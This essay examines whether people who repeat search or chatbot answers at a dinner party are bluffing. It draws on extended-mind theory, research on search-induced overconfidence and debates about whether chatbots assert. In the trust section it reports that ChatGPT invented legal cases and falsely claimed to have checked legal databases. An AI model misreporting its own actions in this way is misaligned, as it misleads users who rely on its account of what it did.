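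Kenneth Aizawa's example of two students, which NDPR recounts, is harder to deal with. Opie attends class, studies and gets 92 in the exam. Otis does none of the work, copies material onto cards, secretly reads them during the exam and also gets 92. When the professor finds out, Otis argues that his cards meet the trust-and-glue conditions, but she fails him anyway. Otis wrote his cards himself, just as Otto wrote his notes. He may have taken nothing in while copying, but the professor would presumably fail him even if he had read each card carefully and believed it. The reviewer suggests that education may have special standards for giving credit, and most exams are meant to test what students can do without their notes, while dinner-party conversation has looser standards.

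The most plausible version of the explanation is that Otto learned the facts earlier and has kept them within easy reach. This distinguishes him from John and from the man with the old notes, and it requires no claim about where the mind ends. But if Otto implies that he knows a lot about Mozart, and knowledge has to be in the head, he is still misleading the guests, however many documentaries he has watched. A defender of this explanation would have to say that Otto implies only that he has taken an interest in Mozart and can answer questions about him. That is less than Carter and Gordon think he implies, but it may be all the guests care about.

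### What people think they know after a search

People are not very good at distinguishing what they know from what they have just looked up. Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on this in 2015. In the first two, searching the internet for explanations made people rate themselves as better able to answer questions on an unrelated topic. Flanagin and Lew (2022) give the example of people who look up the phases of the moon and become more confident about American history. The effect remained in a third experiment, which controlled for the time, content and features of the search. Three more indicated that neither general overconfidence nor a different understanding of what counts as knowledge in the head caused the effect.

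Ward (2021), in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, reported eight experiments with 1,917 participants in total. In the first, people answered ten general knowledge questions, either alone or using Google, then rated their agreement with statements such as "I have a better memory than most people" (an example given in The Psychologist). Using Google inflated people's confidence in their ability to remember and process information. It also made them too optimistic about how much they would know without the internet, according to a blog summary by Bownds (2021). New Statesman reported that delaying the searches by 25 seconds reduced the overconfidence.

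Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the basic result across four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching did, so the reading alone can't account for the difference. One possible cause is the preview that a list of search results gives. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, found that people became more confident in their internal knowledge when information was easier to retrieve. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions* reports an inconclusive attempt to replicate a related finding, a "Google Stroop effect", but this attempt did not test Fisher's or Ward's results.

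Someone like John could therefore realistically read one web page and sincerely think that he knows a lot about Mozart. In a 2017 blog post, Carter and Gordon worry that such people may become intellectually arrogant. They compare these people with Calvisius Sabinus, a Roman described by Seneca. Sabinus relied on expensive slaves to memorise epic poetry and thought that this made him cultured.

But drawing on a longer paper of theirs, Carter and Gordon also suggest that some of this apparent confusion may not be confusion. If someone stores everything in a phone and uses it exactly as other people use memory, they may be right to claim the contents as their own knowledge. Ward is sympathetic to part of this idea. In a passage quoted by PsyPost's *people attribute information they found online to their own memory*, Ward wrote that thinking, remembering and knowing are "often collaborative".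 The title of Ward's paper still describes the result as a mistake.

The experiments can't settle who is right, but they limit how far Carter and Gordon's suggestion can go. A few minutes of searching during an experiment wouldn't integrate anyone with Google, although some participants may have arrived with years of practice. And people who predict a good score on a test without the internet, and then get a poor one, are wrong even if their memory extends to the internet, just as Otto would be wrong to expect to do well without his notebook.

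Ward's 25-second delay made people less confident, as supporters of either view would expect. Someone who thinks memory is confined to the head can say the wait gave people time to notice they were looking things up, while a believer in extended cognition can say it stopped Google from working like a memory.

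## Repeating what a search engine or a chatbot says

Carter and Gordon don't discuss chatbots. Their paper appeared five years before ChatGPT, although they end it by predicting that people will increasingly base what they assert on information in their gadgets. Carter has since written about AI in "Can AI believe?" (2024), with Oscar Piedrahita, and about deferral in "Virtuous deferral" (2026), with Jesper Kallestrup. None of the titles on the University of Glasgow's list of his publications, which includes both papers, suggests that he has applied the argument about John and Otto to chatbots.

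### Who is doing the telling

John learned about No. 8 from testimony, which means that someone told him about it in a way that invited him to take their word for it. The testimony came from Wikipedia's editors, and Google only found the page.

Search engines still have considerable influence over what people believe, because most users read only the first few results. The philosopher Regina Rini uses the term "bent testimony" for a similar case on social media. When someone shares a news story, their friends tend to treat it as the sharer's own word, though there is no settled rule about whether sharing a story means endorsing it. Other philosophers have applied the idea to search engines. A page may rank first because it is relevant to the query or because its claims are likely to be true, and people who say "Google told me" ignore the difference. This claim is about how people treat search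 results, so it can be true even if Google isn't telling anyone anything.

Somebody wrote the sentence that John read, but a chatbot generates its own answer, and the user may be the first person to see it. If that answer is testimony, the teller must be either the chatbot or someone who speaks through it.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

There is a reasonable case that chatbots make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that people use chatbots because the answers are informative often enough. Users complain about a false answer to a question about Mozart, but not that a short story they asked for is false. Chatbots can also give reasons for an answer or withdraw it when a user challenges it, as people expect a human speaker to.

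But many philosophers think that to assert something, a speaker has to understand the words, be capable of believing them and intend to say something. A person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone hasn't asserted it.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making assertions. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model with only its initial training fails the first requirement, since its outputs function at most as likely continuations of a text. Further training for correctness may fix that, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model still fails the second. As Williams and Bayne explain, sanctions in this sense require that people keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility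 is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. The complaints change how it works but don't harm it, and it isn't asserting anything. They think current chatbots are in much the same position, because there is little reason to believe that these chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

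The thermometer is a less decisive example than it looks, because a thermometer also can't explain or defend its readings, and perhaps that is why nobody thinks of them as assertions. Chatbots can, to some extent, explain and defend what they say.

Someone else might be asserting things through the chatbot. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for the request. The comparison suits a recorded airport announcement, since the airport is plainly telling passengers about their flight. A chatbot's answer about Mozart fits less well, because probably nobody at the company that built the chatbot has considered which of his sonatas are in minor keys. Williams and Bayne reject this solution partly because it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for the chatbot's answers as the father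 is for the request. They prefer to call these answers "proto-assertions", a category they reach by considering how people first develop the ability to assert.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that current chatbots can assert. The argument starts from Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative. A cooperative speaker takes the listener's goals into account and tries to get things right for them, which Almotahari calls "discursive respect". A listener who accepts this respect without returning it is mooching. Almotahari argues that nobody owes a chatbot such respect in return, so chatbots can't be showing it. They therefore aren't cooperating, and assertion at its best requires cooperation.

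Anyone who already suspects that people might owe chatbots something will reject the middle step of this argument. The dispute is also partly about the word "assertion", which Almotahari reserves for one way of passing on knowledge, while allowing that a chatbot might pass it on in another way, as a reliable clock does.

Someone who only wants to learn about No. 8 could rely on a source that asserts nothing, as people rely on a clock for the time. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the view that chatbot outputs have meanings and can be true or false, without assuming that the chatbot performs any speech act. If that is right, a user can learn a fact by reading a true sentence that nobody asserted.

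In practice, people seem to treat chatbots as more than clocks. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that users argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive, whereas nobody argues with a thermometer. Petruzella says this evidence is partly introspective. People also get frustrated with printers, so frustration with a chatbot may not show that they treat it as more than an instrument.

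In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly raises a related puzzle: chatbots appear to handle at least some implicatures, but Connolly sees no good reason to credit them with the beliefs that Grice's theory requires of a speaker. This puzzle doesn't affect the dinner party example, because when a guest repeats a chatbot's answer as their own remark, the guest is the one who implies something by it.

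### Passing a challenge back

Who is responsible for the answer matters more if another guest doubts it. Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, gives the example of telling a friend that the Blue Jays won last night's baseball game. If this is false, the friend has a right to blame Boyd. If the friend has repeated it to a third person who doubts it, the friend may also refer that person back to Boyd.

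Philosophers disagree about where these rights come from. One view is that they come from relying on a rational agent, who has a responsibility to get things right. Another is that they arise because the speaker takes responsibility towards the listener. A user therefore has no such rights against a chatbot unless it is a rational agent, on the first view, or can take responsibility, on the second. A third view derives the rights from the rules of assertion, and Boyd notes that this doesn't in principle exclude instruments. If chatbots assert, a user might be entitled to refer someone who doubts the claim to the chatbot.

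Boyd's own proposal is about places such as social media, where users share information and check one another's claims. When a community has vetted information, people can reasonably expect it to meet certain standards, and the community's members share some responsibility if it doesn't. Wikipedia seems to fit this description well, so John could refer a sceptical guest to the page and its editors, but no community has vetted a sentence that a chatbot has just composed.

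*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes a similar point about the text chatbots are trained on. Much of it consists of people telling one another things, but the chatbot learns only from the traces this leaves, and no speaker takes responsibility for its answer. The paper also predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than who said what or what reasons there were to doubt it. A chatbot that links to a web page avoids some of this problem, because the user can pass a challenge on to the page's author, provided the page supports the answer.

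The company that runs the chatbot is another possible target of blame. Boyd describes an artist who fills a park with convincing holograms of cherry blossom. A visitor who is fooled by them can blame the artist for causing a false belief, but not for doing a poor job of finding things out on the visitor's behalf. An AI company is more open to blame than the artist, since it offers its product as a way of getting answers.

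Even if a speaker who hides his source has the right to refer doubters to it, he can't do so without revealing it. John would have to admit that he had just looked at Wikipedia. By hiding his phone, he presents himself as the person who will defend the claim, which he can't do. This may describe his fault better than Carter and Gordon's account does, because it doesn't require him to have implied that he knew other things about Mozart. A chatbot user can be worse off than John, because even after admitting where the claim came from, he may have nobody to refer the doubter to.

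### Three more guests

None of the dinner guests in "Googled Assertion" uses a chatbot, so the next three guests, and the verdicts on them, are additions to Carter and Gordon's story.

Ruth knows nothing about Mozart. She types a question to a chatbot under the table, reads that No. 8 is the other sonata in a minor key, and says so. Walter has for years dictated notes to an AI assistant after every concert and documentary, and it retrieves them when he asks. He glances at his phone and says that Mozart left Paris in September 1778. Colin wears an earpiece connected to an assistant that listens to the conversation and supplies remarks without his asking. He has worn it for years and repeats what he hears without thinking about it. Tonight it prompts him to say that Mozart went on to Munich.

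All three hide what they are doing and give the impression of knowing more about Mozart. As with John, disclosure would remove that impression. It is harder to tell whether they know what they say, and whether the tool is part of their memory.

Ruth is in the same position as John, except that her source is a chatbot. She has no history with it that would make it part of her memory, so she is bluffing even if her answer is right. But admitting where she got her answer would help her listeners more than the same admission would help John's, because they may trust a chatbot less than Wikipedia.

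Walter's case seems similar to Otto's. He accepted the information when he recorded it, and his years of adding notes and acting on what he gets back meet Palermos's feedback requirement much more easily than web searches do. But Otto's notebook contains the sentence Otto wrote, while Walter's assistant may compose a new one. It might add that Mozart stopped in Mannheim on the way, which is true but not in Walter's notes. If Walter reads out the whole sentence, on Carter and Gordon's account he remembers the first half and has only just looked up the second, though he can't tell which part is which.

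*ChatGPT, extended* describes retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind assistants like Walter's. The system fetches passages from an outside store and uses them in its answer, without changing the language model's parameters. The paper applies the technique to the works of Andy Clark to build "Digital Andy", a chatbot that answers questions about the extended mind. It then asks whether Digital Andy is itself an extended system, with the store in roughly the role of Otto's notebook. On that view, Walter's notes might be part of the assistant's memory as well as his own.

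Walter could avoid the problem by having the assistant show him his notes word for word. The assistant would then work like Otto's notebook, but be easier to search.

Of the guests, Colin poses the most difficulty for Carter and Gordon. His earpiece resembles the way facts often come to mind without anyone trying to recall them, while habitual Googling has no clear counterpart in the head. The earpiece is always available, he automatically believes what it supplies, and what he says affects what it supplies next. He seems to pass both tests for integration more easily than Otto, who has to find the right page.

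But Colin had never come across these facts about Mozart until he heard them in his ear. It would be strange to say that he knew them all when he sat down to dinner, and the other guests would probably feel at least as cheated by him as by John. So integration doesn't seem to be enough. Requiring the speaker to have learned the facts earlier would exclude Colin but not Walter, at least for the part of the sentence that Walter had recorded.

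Colin's case also shows that a bluff can be hard to expose. A listener could have exposed John with one follow-up question, but Colin could answer such questions all evening.

Clark is sympathetic to partnerships between people and AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he says that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly incorporate resources outside the body, and that recognising this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. Colin and his earpiece may well be such a system, and a very good one for talking about Mozart. But it doesn't follow that Colin knows everything the system can produce, any more than a member of a research team knows everything the team could tell a journalist.

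### How far to trust the answer

Ruth and Colin can learn facts from a chatbot only if its answers are reliable enough. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, thinks that a chatbot can't be an authority, because it has a model of what people write but no independent connection to what they write about. He cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and the chatbot replied that it had checked legal databases, to which it had no access. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, report a simpler mistake from March of that year. Heersmink asked Google and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. Google gave 1503, and ChatGPT gave 1802.

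These errors are weak evidence about current chatbots, which are much more accurate and often search the web before answering. Magnus's general argument also doesn't show that Ruth can't learn about Mozart from a chatbot. She needs a source whose answers are reliably true, whether or not it has any concern for the truth. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, holds that some AI systems are already epistemic authorities because of their demonstrated reliability.

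Magnus's other argument, which has held up better, is that no single figure can express how reliable chatbots are, because their reliability depends on the model, the version, the topic and even the wording of the question. Ruth can probably trust a chatbot's answer about Mozart's sonatas, because people have written a great deal about them. An answer about the sonatas of one of his forgotten pupils would be less reliable, though it might be worded just as confidently.

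This makes automatic trust a bad policy, though integration seems to require it. An error in Otto's notebook stays there until he corrects it, but a chatbot may answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Magnus advises against an unquestioning attitude, and Lange thinks that an AI's answers should add to a user's own reasons instead of replacing them. Walter has some reasons of his own because he has seen the documentaries, but Ruth and Colin have almost none. Heersmink and colleagues add that a chat's smooth back-and-forth and the chatbot's use of "I" can lead people to trust it more than they should. The ease of use that helps a chatbot pass as part of someone's memory therefore also makes its errors harder to notice.

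Chatbots also supply opinions. Ruth might repeat one and say that No. 8 is the bleakest thing Mozart wrote for the piano. Kallestrup and Cavasin's *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics* describes Ernest Sosa as distinguishing practical questions, on which people defer to authorities for information, from questions of value, on which they seek their own insight. Kallestrup and Cavasin consider this too simple. But even if deferring about music were respectable, Ruth's opinion would mislead the guests, because they would assume that she had heard the sonata. Extended knowledge wouldn't help her, since Otto could fill his notebook with other people's opinions of No. 8 without ever having listened to it.

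### What chatbot users think of their own abilities

The experiments on search engines suggested that people mistake what they can look up for what they know. Recent experiments with chatbots suggest something similar, but they mostly measure something else.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used a language model on problems scored like the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the first experiment, they scored about three points above a baseline for people without such help, but overestimated their scores by about four points on average. The weakest performers usually overrate themselves most, but with AI help this pattern weakened or disappeared.

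Participants who overestimate their score with a chatbot's help may be overrating the chatbot rather than themselves. To find out whether people claim the chatbot's knowledge as their own, an experimenter would have to ask how well they expect to do without it, as Ward did with Google.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, come closer, because they compared students' perceived understanding with their actual understanding. They used interviews with 16 students to design a system with three ways of interacting with a language model. One of these, "future-self explanations", took more mental effort than the others but brought students' perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains. Ruth's chatbot gave her a finished answer, so she had no such chance to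 discover how little she understood.

People may also rely on chatbots more than they realise. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants in total. On average, participants predicted they would use AI less often than other participants actually did, and they expected it to save more time and effort than it did. Some users may therefore be closer to Otto's habitual reliance than they think, although people can use a chatbot often without automatically believing it.

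As such help becomes common, listeners may also become less ready to infer expertise from what someone says. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* points out that a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so the work no longer shows how competent its author is. If half the table had earpieces, the guests would have no reason to take anyone for an expert because of one fact, and they would infer from Ruth's remark only that she could find things out. She would no longer be bluffing, though she would know no more about Mozart than before. Guests who had spent years listening to him would find it harder to get credit for what they had learned.
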